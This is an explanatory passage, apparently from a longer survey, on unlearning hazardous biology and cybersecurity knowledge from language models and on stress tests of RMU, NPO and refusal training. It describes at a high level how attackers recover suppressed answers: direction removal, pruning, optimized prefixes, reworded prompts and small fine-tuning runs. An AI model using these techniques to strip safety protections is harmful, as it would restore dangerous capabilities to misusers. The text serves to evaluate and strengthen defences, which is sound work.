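The target is the same for every token in every forget text. If training reached it exactly, layer ℓ would output the same vector for all hazardous text, and the later layers could not distinguish one question from another. In practice, the activations also become much larger. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to the open-weight model Yi-34B, the size of its activations on the forget set rose sharply after about 200 steps, but on general biology and computing texts it stayed close to that of the original model.

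In RMU, the size of the activations seems to matter more than their direction. RMU's first form, CUT, pushed activations along the difference between those produced by a prompt calling the model a novice and those produced by one calling it an expert. Further tests showed that CUT worked by enlarging the activations, so Li and colleagues replaced that direction with a random one. RMU therefore does not try to make the model resemble a novice.

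The researchers compute the loss only at layer ℓ and update only layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ. This saves memory, which made unlearning feasible in the larger models. Within those layers they change only the MLPs, which they take to encode knowledge. They chose layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and for Mixtral-8x7B, a larger open-weight model, and layer 15 for Yi-34B. They found the values of c and α by trial, setting c to 6.5 for Zephyr and 300 for the other two, and α to 1,200 for Zephyr, 350 for Yi and 1,600 for Mixtral. They tried between 150 and 500 gradient steps, alternating between biology and cybersecurity texts.

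To build the cybersecurity forget set, the team searched GitHub for passages on attack techniques. They had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detail useful in an attack, and kept those that scored at least 9.

RMU's developers collected texts from neighbouring subjects for the retain set, such as general biology papers and GitHub passages on databases and operating systems, but used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, because training on nearby subjects could teach the model the unwanted material again. The developers released the unused sets for others to try.

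### Scores after unlearning

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three older methods on Zephyr-7B, then applied RMU to the two larger models. The scores are percentages, except on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates a model's conversational replies from 1 to 10. Virology and computer security are two MMLU subjects.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU, all | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security | MT-Bench |
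|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 | 7.33 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 37.4 | 53.0 | 1.00 |
| SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 40.3 | 62.0 | 1.43 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 38.0 | 52.0 | 5.48 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 45.0 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 57.2 | 84.0 | 7.65 |
| RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 22.3 | 46.0 | 7.59 |
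| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 8.30 |
| RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 34.3 | 58.0 | 8.17 |

RMU brought the WMDP scores of all three models to within about nine points of the 25% expected from guessing. It lowered their overall MMLU scores by between 1.0 and 2.0 points and barely changed their conversation scores. The team did not try to unlearn chemistry, so the chemistry scores are a further check on precision. Zephyr scored 45.8% both before and after RMU, Mixtral fell from 55.2% to 54.7%, and Yi fell from 58.6% to 55.4%.

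The older methods did much worse. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on random answers and a retain loss. It lowered each WMDP score by only about four points, while MMLU fell by 13.4 points and the conversation score dropped to the bottom of the scale. SCRUB trains a copy of the model so that its outputs differ from the original's on the forget set and match them on the retain set. It lowered the biology score more than LLMU did, but left a model that could hardly hold a conversation. SSD shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. It lowered MMLU by 17.4 points.

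This comparison shows that RMU did better than these three methods, but not that it is the best available. The comparison did not include NPO or MaxEnt. The team had to adapt SCRUB and SSD, which were developed for image classifiers, but they did try a range of settings for all three methods. They also point out that SCRUB is known to perform poorly when most of the relevant training examples are missing, as is normal when the aim is to remove a whole field of knowledge.

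### Damage to neighbouring subjects

MMLU covers 57 subjects, so its overall score can hide heavy losses in a few of them. Zephyr's score on virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give, and its score on computer security fell from 65% to 45%. Yi's scores fell further, by 34.9 points on virology and 38 on computer security. The questions in both subjects are introductory, and a safe model should still be able to answer them. Scores fell less in subjects slightly further from the hazardous topics. Zephyr's score fell from 68.1% to 63.2% on college biology and from 50% to 49% on college computer science.

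Li and colleagues conclude that RMU unlearns too much, and they attribute this to the retain set. Wikitext preserves the model's general abilities but contains little that distinguishes hazardous virology from ordinary virology. The experts who wrote WMDP drew that distinction carefully, but it isn't available to RMU.

The team also tested RMU on harmless subjects from MMLU, using textbooks as the forget sets to make Zephyr unlearn them. Unlearning physics lowered its physics score from 38.8% to 27.0%, but also lowered its score on mathematics, which it was supposed to keep, from 34.6% to 29.2%. Unlearning economics lowered that score from 60.2% to 27.3%, while the neighbouring subject of econometrics lost only 4.4 points. The side effects were worst for law. Unlearning international and professional law lowered the score on those subjects from 56.7% to 27.8%, but jurisprudence, which was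 not a target, fell even more, from 71.3% to 37.0%.

How much a developer would mind depends on who uses the model. Someone writing fiction may never notice, but a virology student or a network administrator would. The proposal to give approved professionals the complete model would solve part of this problem, but a student with an elementary question is unlikely to be on the approved list.

### First tests of robustness

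Li and colleagues looked for suppressed knowledge in two ways, and took both results as signs that RMU was robust.

Li and colleagues first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a weighted sum of a model's activations. They trained the probes on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half, at every layer of the model. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and the team concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially.

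The probe result is weak evidence that RMU removes hazardous knowledge. RMU trains the model to replace its activations on hazardous text at layer ℓ with a fixed vector, so a probe at that layer or later should find little even if the weights could still produce the answers. The result shows that the unlearned model no longer computes the answers in a form that a linear probe can find, but a small repair to the changed layers might restore the computation.

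The second test used GCG, an automated search that adds a string of tokens to a prompt and uses the model's gradients to adjust them until the model begins its reply as the attacker wants. The researchers took one biology and one cybersecurity question from WMDP and reworded them so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer. GCG got the original model to answer both in fewer than 50 steps. The model treated with RMU still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a high-end graphics processor.

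Li and colleagues call this experiment qualitative, and two questions are too few to estimate how often such an attack would work. GCG is also built to defeat refusals, where a model can answer once it gets past the opening words. An unlearned model whose activations go wrong on any hazardous text may need a different kind of attack, and later researchers used stronger tests. A model never trained on virology would probably give fluent but wrong answers, as the substitute oracle did on TOFU, so the gibberish suggests that RMU disrupts the model's processing as well as lowering its scores.

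In a third experiment, however, Li and colleagues used the first version of their method to unlearn cybersecurity in Mistral-7B, then fine-tuned the model on the cybersecurity forget set until its loss stopped falling. The model's WMDP cybersecurity score recovered. They reported that the method does not prevent relearning and that people can "trivially" restore the knowledge to an open-weight model. They asked others to work on the problem.

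This experiment cannot settle whether the knowledge stayed in the weights, because the researchers fine-tuned on the same texts they had used for unlearning. But the result weakens the case for unlearning as a protection against customers who fine-tune closed models. A customer with similar texts could try the same thing, and the provider would have to rely on screening the customer's training data to stop it.

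## Unlearning and refusal training under the same attacks

The relearning experiment in the WMDP paper did not show whether the knowledge had stayed in the weights or had been relearned from the training texts. In September 2024, Łucki and colleagues ran tests designed to distinguish these possibilities, and applied the same tests to a model trained only to refuse. The July 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* still calls their study the most comprehensive adversarial evaluation of the leading unlearning methods.

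By their criterion, unlearning has failed if significant accuracy returns either without a change to the weights or after fine-tuning on unrelated data. They do not say how much accuracy is significant.

### Three protected copies of one model

The team compared three protected versions of Zephyr-7B. They used the RMU model that the method's developers had published and trained the other two themselves, one with NPO and one with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train an assistant to refuse requests. NPO without a retain loss ruined the model in pilot runs, so they added one.

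DPO is the method from which NPO was derived. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋ to the same prompt x, its loss is

L = −(1/β) · log σ(β · [log (P(y₊ | x) / P₀(y₊ | x)) − log (P(y₋ | x) / P₀(y₋ | x))])

where P₀ again stands for the original model's probabilities and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability, compared with the original model, and as the rejected answer loses it. NPO keeps only the term for the rejected answer, so the two methods penalise hazardous answers in almost the same way, but DPO also gives the model something to say instead.

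The team had a version of GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions from the WMDP forget and retain texts to use as training data. For a hazardous question, the preferred answer was one of 80 stock refusals and the rejected answer was the correct option with its letter. For a harmless question, the correct option was preferred and the refusal was rejected. NPO used the correct answers to the hazardous questions as its forget set.

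Refusal training could lower the WMDP score here, even though the test does not account for refusals, because DPO trained the model directly against giving the correct letter. It was also narrower than a commercial assistant's refusal training, since it covered only the subject to be unlearned. The team chose this to make the comparison fair, but their results may not carry over exactly to ordinary refusal training.

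RMU, NPO and DPO all lowered the biology score from 64.4% to just under 30%. RMU also lowered the MMLU score by one point, NPO by six and DPO by more than eight.

### The five tests

Four of the tests leave the training of the model alone. The fifth fine-tunes it.

**Reading intermediate layers.** A language model turns the activations of its last layer into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens, an interpretability technique, applies the same conversion to earlier layers. The researchers used it to see which of the four answer letters the model favoured at each layer. If an unlearning method changed only the last few layers, the right answer would still show up in the earlier ones.

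**Removing a direction.** The team ran hazardous questions through the original and protected models and took the difference between their average activations at each layer. They then erased that direction from the protected model's activations as it answered, using the formula Arditi and colleagues had used to erase refusal. One direction per layer cannot encode the answers to 1,273 questions, so any accuracy that returns must come from knowledge still in the protected model.

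In the pruning attack, the researchers rated each weight for its importance to the hazardous texts and to general ability, then set to zero those that mattered only to the hazardous texts. Deleting weights cannot add knowledge to a model, so if its score on hazardous knowledge rises, the deleted weights were suppressing knowledge it still had.

GCG, the automated search that had failed against RMU, targets the opening of the model's reply, but RMU disrupts the model as soon as it reads hazardous text, before it replies. The team therefore searched for a prefix to place before the question, and judged candidates partly by how closely the protected model's activations matched the original model's. They optimized each prefix on six questions and then tested it on the whole benchmark.

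**Fine-tuning on few or harmless examples.** The team fine-tuned each model on 5 to 1,000 examples from the forget set, the retain set or Wikitext. With ten examples, training took only thirty gradient steps.

The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, with general ability in the last row.

| Test | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
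| Reading intermediate layers (best layer) | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Removing a direction at each layer | – | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Pruning | – | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Optimized prefix | – | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | – | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | – | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| MMLU, no attack | 58.1 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

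The scores for intermediate layers are slightly inflated because the team reported the best layer for each model. Picking the best layer also raises the original model's score from 64.4% to 66.2%.

### How much came back

The fine-tuning results are easier to compare as a share of the accuracy that each method had taken away:

share recovered = (score after attack − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

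After ten retain-set examples, the RMU model had recovered (61.6 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 31.7 / 34.5, or about 92%, of its lost accuracy. The DPO model had recovered about 80% and the NPO model about 66%. General ability fell by less than two points in each case. After 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models had fully recovered.

Two details of the design weaken the comparison between methods. First, the retain set for biology, which the researchers call "unrelated", consists of general biology papers. These exclude the hazardous subject but are closer to it than "unrelated" suggests. Still, ten passages of general biology could hardly teach a model to answer hundreds of questions about virology, so this does little to support the claim that unlearning removed the knowledge. Second, the team fine-tuned the RMU model on article text but the NPO and DPO models on multiple-choice questions.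 The NPO and DPO models had learned to avoid correct letters in that format, so practice in giving them again may have undone the training more directly than article text would have. The gap between RMU and the other two could therefore be larger or smaller than the shares suggest.

The most striking result came from removing directions, which fully restored RMU's score without changing any weights. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai had already attacked RMU this way in a July 2024 post, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. Łucki and colleagues report that removing Arditi and Chughtai's single direction at every layer brings accuracy to 54.2%. They did better by allowing a different direction at each layer, and for RMU they needed only the three layers that its training had changed. Removing the direction at layer 7 alone still gave 56.7%.

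The result for layer 7 shows that RMU's training falls well short of its target, a single vector for all hazardous text. Every later layer depends on the output of layer 7, and the model could answer most questions once a single direction was removed, so that output must still have contained the details of each question, along with a large disturbance.

To test an attacker who has only the unlearned model and so cannot compare it with the original, the team estimated the direction from the unlearned model's own activations on hazardous and harmless text. RMU's score then rose to between 52.5% and 54.6%, depending on the harmless text, and NPO's to between 42.2% and 49.4%. Access to the original model therefore helps the attacker, but much of the accuracy returns without it.

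In the pruning test, a small share of each model's weights caused most of the suppression of hazardous knowledge. Zeroing 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model, 2.0% in the NPO model and 2.4% in the DPO model raised each model's score by at least ten points.

The cybersecurity results support the same conclusion but are less informative, because the original model scores only 42.6%. Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples brought RMU's score from 27.7% to 41.7%, and the scores of NPO and DPO to 40.0%.

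### Where unlearning did better than refusal training

Łucki and colleagues conclude that the unlearning methods mainly obscure knowledge, as safety training does, though their table shows two differences between the approaches.

Correct answers can be read from the original model at layer 19, but in the RMU model they stay close to chance at every layer. Reading the layers recovers the most accuracy from the DPO model, 48.2% according to the paper's table and 56% according to its text. The RMU result agrees with the failure of linear probes in the WMDP paper, and it suggests that RMU suppresses knowledge earlier and more thoroughly than refusal training does. However, each of the other four tests recovered more accuracy from the RMU model than from the DPO model.

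NPO held up best, with the lowest score of the three after each of those four tests, which the researchers see as "signs of deep unlearning". They suggest that gradient ascent, which NPO is based on, may be a promising way to remove knowledge from the weights. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a benchmark study, also finds that methods in this family are generally more resilient to relearning from material on the forgotten subject.

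However, NPO also lowered MMLU by six points, which makes its resistance harder to interpret. A model with less general ability would score lower on biology even if it had kept every hazardous fact, so one should not expect an attack to return it to 64.4%. Removing directions lowered the NPO model's MMLU score further, to 45.6%, so its low biology score after that test partly reflects damage from the attack. The three-point gap between NPO and DPO under the optimized prefix is about the size of the sampling error in one score. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* adds that multiple-choice tests such as MMLU cannot fully capture how much methods like NPO make a model forget by accident, so the true loss may be larger. Training on 1,000 retain-set examples restored the NPO model too.

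The evidence favours NPO over refusal training by a modest margin, and it favours RMU only for its smaller side effects. Neither result supports the WMDP paper's claim that a model without the knowledge cannot reveal it.

### Recovery through the prompt

The optimized prefix matters for a different reason from the other tests. The team needed the weights to find it, but it is only text, so anyone could send it to a model through a provider's service.

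They also attacked RMU by altering the questions. They suspected that RMU, which changes only early layers, depends on surface features such as particular words. Inserting stray characters at regular intervals changed little. They then used the model's activations to find the words that set off RMU's disruption, and altered only those. The RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model on these questions. The same questions, prepared using Zephyr, also raised the accuracy of a Mixtral-8x7B model treated with RMU by up to 29%. An attacker might therefore develop such prompts on an open model and use them on a closed one, though the evidence is one transfer between two models unlearned by the same method.

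Other groups have looked for remaining knowledge with prompts, which require no access to the weights. An early example is *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which examined the Harry Potter model released by Eldan and Russinovich. Its tests included questions in other languages, jailbreak prompts, passages about the books placed in the prompt, and probes of the activations. According to Łucki and colleagues, the probes extracted knowledge from the unlearned model at rates comparable to those for the original. Probes find almost nothing in models unlearned with RMU, which shows that a probe's result depends heavily on where in the model the unlearning method acts.

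Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and LLMU with simple prompt changes and reported that accuracy on unlearning benchmarks rose by up to 1750%. An increase of 1750% multiplies a score by 18.5, and no score can exceed 100%, so the starting score must have been 5.4% or less, far below what guessing gives. A score that low suggests that the model was not producing usable answers before the prompt changed, and that the new prompt partly fixed the format.

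In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on models from three families, using the WMDP biology questions. They rewrote the questions as conversations and poems, translated them, replaced technical terms, and put irrelevant text in English, Latin or Hindi in front of them. For each question they recorded what the model wrote and which of the four answer letters it gave the highest probability. When a model wrote no valid letter, they scored that answer as 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

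Only 40% of the RMU model's answers to the unaltered questions were in a valid format, and about 40% of those were right. With ELM (Erasure of Language Memory, a 2024 method), 90% of answers were in a valid format, but overall accuracy was still about 30%. Adding Hindi filler text raised the ELM model's accuracy to 57.3%, against 66.5% for the original Zephyr-7B, and probes could then also find the answers in its activations. No other method showed a comparable rise under any of the prompts. Across methods, the letter probabilities showed little more knowledge than the written answers did, so the researchers conclude that many earlier reports of recovered knowledge reflected the format of the answers.

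They also describe RMU as having robustly removed the knowledge, but their tests used only prompts and linear probes, which cannot establish that. Łucki and colleagues had already recovered RMU's full score on the same base model by other means. The study does show that RMU withstands simple rephrasing by someone without the weights, the kind of attacker RMU's developers had in mind. Four other methods in the study, including two designed to resist tampering, also withstood the prompts, but they reduced the models' general ability, so some of the low scores may reflect that damage.

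### Replacing RMU's random direction

RMU pushes hazardous text towards a random direction. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, asked what happens if the direction means something. They found directions in the activations that correspond to truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal, and trained models to add one of them to the activations on hazardous text. If λ is the direction, the forget loss is

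L_forget = ‖M_updated(x_f) − (M_frozen(x_f) + c·λ)‖²

Unlike RMU's target, this one keeps the original activation and shifts it by the same amount for every text. Models trained this way scored between 26% and 30% on WMDP biology, about as low as RMU, but they also had side effects. For example, the version of Zephyr trained towards truthfulness did better than the original on TruthfulQA.

The researchers then ran the five tests on their own models. Removing a direction restored the biology score to between 62.5% and 63.8%, whichever vector they had used, compared with 63.9% for the original. This is roughly what one would expect from the loss, since subtracting a constant shift gives back the original activation. They found nothing with the logit lens, and the optimized prefix worked only on the refusal model, raising its score from 26.2% to 41.4%.

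Fine-tuning gave the most informative result. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained towards a random direction on five texts from the cybersecurity forget set, and its biology score rose from 26.8% to 58.1%. Those texts contain almost nothing about virology, so the result meets the criterion of Łucki and colleagues more clearly than their own experiment with general biology papers, though it applies to a close relative of RMU rather than RMU itself. In the versions trained towards truthfulness, sentiment or refusal, the same five texts raised the biology score by at most five points, and fine-tuning on Wikitext did not recover the knowledge. Dang and colleagues concede that their method may amount to "superficial masking", and they tested only models of seven or eight billion parameters.

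### Filters in front of an unchanged model

Łucki and colleagues left out Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (ECO), a method that had better WMDP results than RMU. ECO leaves the language model unchanged. It uses a small classifier to detect questions on the forbidden subject, then adds noise to the numbers that represent the prompt, so the model receives a garbled question.

Whether ECO counts as unlearning depends on the definition. Its developers judge success by whether its outputs match those of an oracle model on average, a test that a good enough filter can pass. Łucki and colleagues reply that large models memorise much of their training data and that an attacker can retrieve knowledge that never shows in ordinary outputs, so a definition has to consider either the model's internals or an adversary. They regard ECO as a safety filter that answers with noise instead of a stock refusal.

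Their practical objection is that an attacker only has to defeat the filter, a classifier much smaller than the language model, and researchers have studied attacks on classifiers of that type for years. The team sketched possible weaknesses but did not test them. Someone who has the weights of an open model can more easily just run the model without the filter. The provider of a closed model controls the filter and can keep it in place, and in that case the filter may protect as well as suppression inside the weights does. But a low WMDP score with a filter in place shows how well the filter works, not what the model knows.

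### When an attack fails

Each successful test above shows that knowledge remained, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that it was removed. For example, GCG and linear probes both failed against RMU, and then an adapted GCG and the removal of one direction per layer succeeded.

The choice of attack can also change which method looks strongest. After Dang and colleagues fine-tuned their truthfulness model on five hazardous biology texts, its biology score was 25.3%, slightly lower than before the attack. By that test, the model resisted relearning completely, but removing a direction raised its score to 62.8%.

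The format of the prompt also affects accuracy. Łucki and colleagues found one prefix that raised the RMU model's accuracy to 51.4% when they wrapped the question in chat markers, but left it at 31.2% without them. One of their early DPO models, trained only on chat-formatted prompts, scored 28.7% in that format and 46.8% outside it. A model can evidently learn to withhold an answer in one format and still give it in another, so testing only one format may miss most of the remaining knowledge.

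WMDP accuracy can also overstate what an attack recovers, because it measures whether the model ranks the right letter first, and a model can regain that ability without being able to explain the answer. When the researchers applied 24 different prefixes to the RMU model, those that gave the highest accuracy did not always make its writing coherent, and some that made it fluent left it confidently wrong. A score of 54% after an attack shows that information about the answers is still in the weights, but an attacker who wanted a usable explanation might need to do more work.

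One response is to report the worst case. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) scores RMU, NPO, ELM and two other methods by the highest accuracy that any of a varied set of jailbreaks achieves. This is a fairer measure than a single attack, but it is still a lower bound on what the model knows, because adding another attack can raise the score but never lower it.

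## Fine-tuning experiments that bring unlearned knowledge back

Fine-tuning can uncover knowledge that a model still has, but it can also teach the model something new, and either one raises its test score. Łucki and colleagues limited new learning by using very little text, in one test only ten passages of general biology. A more direct solution is to give the same fine-tuning to a control model that never had the knowledge. If both models get the same score, the training text probably taught both of them. If the unlearned model scores higher, the difference must come from something left in its weights.

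This control is hard to get for hazardous knowledge, because ordinary models pick it up during pretraining and few researchers can afford to pretrain another model without it. Researchers therefore use other methods to rule out that fine-tuning taught the model the answers. Some keep the answers out of the fine-tuning text. Some first teach a model harmless facts, so that the version without those facts can serve as the control. Others fine-tune on one group of facts and test on another.

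### Relearning from public text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, first released in June 2024, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can fine-tune the unlearned model but has neither the original model nor the whole forget set. The fine-tuning text covers related subjects and is not supposed to contain any of the answers.

For the WMDP test, the researchers picked 15 questions, looked up public articles on the subjects mentioned in them, and had GPT-4 write paragraphs of general background. They then used a language model to remove any passage that answered a question. After fine-tuning the unlearned model on this text for one or two passes, they asked it 70 WMDP questions, 40 on biology and 30 on cybersecurity, without the answer options. GPT-4 rated each written answer from 1 to 10. The table gives the results for Zephyr-7B and its MT-Bench conversation scores.

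| Zephyr-7B | WMDP answers, unlearned | WMDP answers, relearned | MT-Bench, unlearned | MT-Bench, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.92 | – | 7.33 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 | 6.20 | 4.70 | 7.12 |
| Gradient difference | 1.29 | 6.13 | 1.10 | 7.00 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL retain loss | 2.19 | 6.14 | 4.88 | 7.13 |
| NPO | 1.29 | 4.97 | 3.59 | 7.01 |
| SCRUB | 1.06 | 5.87 | 2.85 | 7.13 |

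Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern with lower scores. Its original score was 3.69, and the five methods lowered it to between 1.0 and 2.61. Relearning raised it to between 3.03 and 4.0.

Unlearning had badly damaged these models, and the fine-tuning repaired their general ability along with their answers on WMDP. Part of the rise in the WMDP column therefore comes from the models writing coherently again. GPT-4 may also give a decent rating to a fluent, relevant answer that contains mistakes. Three of the five relearned models outscored the original, which suggests the ratings are only a rough measure of knowledge.

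Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving a multiple-choice test to a model unlearned with gradient ascent. Its accuracy was 24.7% before relearning, 47.8% after fine-tuning on the background text, and 43.8% after fine-tuning on a German version. Fine-tuning on gibberish left accuracy at 25.1%, so in this case fine-tuning alone was not enough to bring the answers back. The background text may still have taught the model something, but the researchers had prepared it for only 15 questions, so it could hardly have supplied answers across the whole benchmark.

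Relearning after RMU raised Zephyr's multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9% to 48.1%, close to the original 51.8%, but the rating of its written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, and most of those answers repeated one token. When the researchers first zeroed the weights that RMU had corrupted and then fine-tuned the model, the rating rose to 4.84, while multiple-choice accuracy reached only 40.3%. An attacker who wants usable text from an RMU model therefore has to do more than fine-tune it, and has to know which layer the developers changed.

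The same team also tried unlearning with LoRA, which saves memory by training a small set of added weights instead of all the model's weights. They warn that knowledge unlearned this way is easier to recover, but their ratings do not clearly support this. After relearning, the LoRA versions scored between 5.1 and 5.2, lower than the fully trained versions for two of the three methods compared.

### Controls that never had the knowledge

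For TOFU and Harry Potter, Hu and colleagues could use as a proper control the pretrained model from before they fine-tuned it on the material.

In the TOFU experiment, the small model Phi-1.5 was trained on facts about the fictitious authors, then made to forget ten of them by gradient ascent. The fine-tuning text mentioned only one book by each of the ten, and the model had to name their other books. After 30 steps of fine-tuning, the unlearned model succeeded for 40% of the authors. A control, Phi-1.5 given only the fine-tuning text, succeeded for none after 15, 30, 48 or 60 steps, so the unlearned model's answers must have come from knowledge still in its weights. The 40% is imprecise because it covers only ten authors, but the control's score of zero makes the comparison clear.

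More training sometimes weakened the attack. The attack's success rate on the unlearned model fell to 30% after 48 steps and 20% after 60, as the model began to imitate the titles it had just been trained on. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on models that had gone through little unlearning, and less often on models that had gone through more.

A second experiment used the unlearning method of Eldan and Russinovich on a model trained on the Harry Potter books. The attackers fine-tuned the model on excerpts from one book, after deleting every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger", and then asked it questions whose answer was her name. The attack again succeeded more than 70% of the time when unlearning had been brief.

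In a third experiment, the researchers made Llama-2-7b-chat memorise a few paragraphs from one of the novels and then unlearn them. The fine-tuning text was a summary of facts about the three main characters, written by GPT-4. They used ROUGE-L to measure how closely the model reproduced the paragraphs. This score is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and it runs from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.84 before unlearning. Gradient ascent lowered this to 0.19, and relearning raised it to 0.78. With NPO, the score was 0.03 after unlearning and 0.72 after relearning. A pretrained model fine-tuned on the same summary scored 0.14, the same as without fine-tuning, so it had not learned the novel's wording from the summary.

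These controls are strong evidence that the knowledge was still in the model. But the researchers had recently added that knowledge by fine-tuning, often word for word, and a model may store it differently from what it learned throughout pretraining.

### How related the text has to be

Hu and colleagues argue that relearning works better when the fine-tuning text is more closely related to the forgotten material. They tested this by having a model memorise lists of English first names, in which they repeated the pair "Anthony Mark". They then made the model unlearn them and fine-tuned it on fragments that ended at "Anthony", before "Mark" appeared. When the lists had contained the pair seven times, the model completed it in every test after 17 steps. The success rate was 97% when the pair had appeared five times, 23% for three times and zero for once. Fine-tuning on unrelated text was much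 less effective, with a success rate of 20% for a list of women's names and 9% for gibberish.

Several of the same researchers later built BLUR, a benchmark that sorts fine-tuning text into three levels of relevance, and reported that more relevant text brought back more knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in that comparison. BLUR gives the model one pass over each set of texts, but the sets differ in size, so some get more gradient steps than others. When Yoon's team gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best score reached during fine-tuning, most of the advantage of the more relevant text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even meaningless Latin filler recovered about as much knowledge as passages about Harry Potter. Taking the best score tends to favour sets whose results fluctuate, so the differences between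 sets may be somewhat larger than these figures suggest.

Yoon and colleagues propose that the form of the sentences matters more than their subject. They measured the similarity of two strings by counting the fewest single-character edits d that turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − d / length of the longer string

They then returned to TOFU and had a model forget ten authors. The test questions gave details such as an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. One set of fine-tuning questions was about the same ten authors but never asked for their names. The other set used the same wording as the test questions to ask for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

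Fine-tuning on questions about other authors consistently recovered more. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, no amount of fine-tuning on the same authors brought back their names, but a few steps on other authors did. The fine-tuning questions contained none of those names, which is good evidence that the names were still in the weights. The result is less certain for hazardous knowledge. TOFU's questions follow a few templates, and BLUR's three sets for WMDP are a weak test because they differ little in similarity (0.18 to 0.22).

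In WMDP, the subject of the fine-tuning text still seems to matter, though it need not match the subject being tested. Dang and colleagues used cybersecurity texts to restore biology scores in models trained on a variant of RMU, and found that biology texts could restore cybersecurity scores as well. Fine-tuning on text unrelated to either field did not restore them.

If the form of the training data matters as much as Yoon's team believe, a provider that sells fine-tuning cannot rely on screening customers' data by topic. Questions about other people or other harmless subjects would pass the screen and might still reverse the unlearning. LoRA makes this easier, since Yoon and colleagues found that fine-tuning with it recovered the names faster than training all the weights.

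### Training on some facts and testing on others

The experiments above reduce the risk of teaching by choosing the text carefully. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, remove most of that risk through the choice of facts. They begin with a definition. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the weights of the trained model and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, then the information is gone if

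I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model trained in that world would have slightly different weights. After perfect unlearning, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two worlds the model came from. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

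Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They split the forgotten facts at random into two sets, T and V, and give the attacker only T. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T, and the researchers then test it on V.

Suppose that 100 people in an invented village each keep a parrot, and each owner picked its name at random from the same four names. A model trained on the full list answers every question about the parrots correctly. After unlearning, it gets 25% right, the same as guessing. An attacker then fine-tunes it on the names of 80 parrots and asks about the other 20. This training can undo a general habit of answering wrongly about parrots, but the 80 names give no clue to the other 20, so a model that had lost the list would still get only about five of the 20 right. If it gets 18 right, the names must still have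 been in its weights after unlearning, since the odds of guessing that well are about one in 600 million.

The attacker can therefore use far more data than in earlier relearning tests. Most of those tests had to keep the fine-tuning set small, because a larger one might have contained the answers.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and built four sets of 785 questions each, with 628 in T and 157 in V. One set asked for the years of events in the twentieth century. Another used MMLU subjects, grouped so that knowing one group would help little with another. The third was a version of WMDP without questions that shared information or tested skills. For the fourth, they invented people with random birth years and fine-tuned the model on these facts. They unlearned the facts from ordinary prose and ran the attack with multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not succeed just by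 suppressing one format.

They tested gradient difference, RMU, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. For each method they chose a strength that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on material it was meant to keep. Their measure of success for the attack is

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after the attack / accuracy on V of the original model after the attack

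For the three sets of facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% with every method. This measure somewhat overstates recovery, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 70%, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, so the attack would have restored about 81% of the original model's accuracy above chance.

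Even when the researchers used RMU so aggressively that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, the attack recovered most of the answers about years, so the retain loss was not what limited unlearning.

#### Checking the test itself

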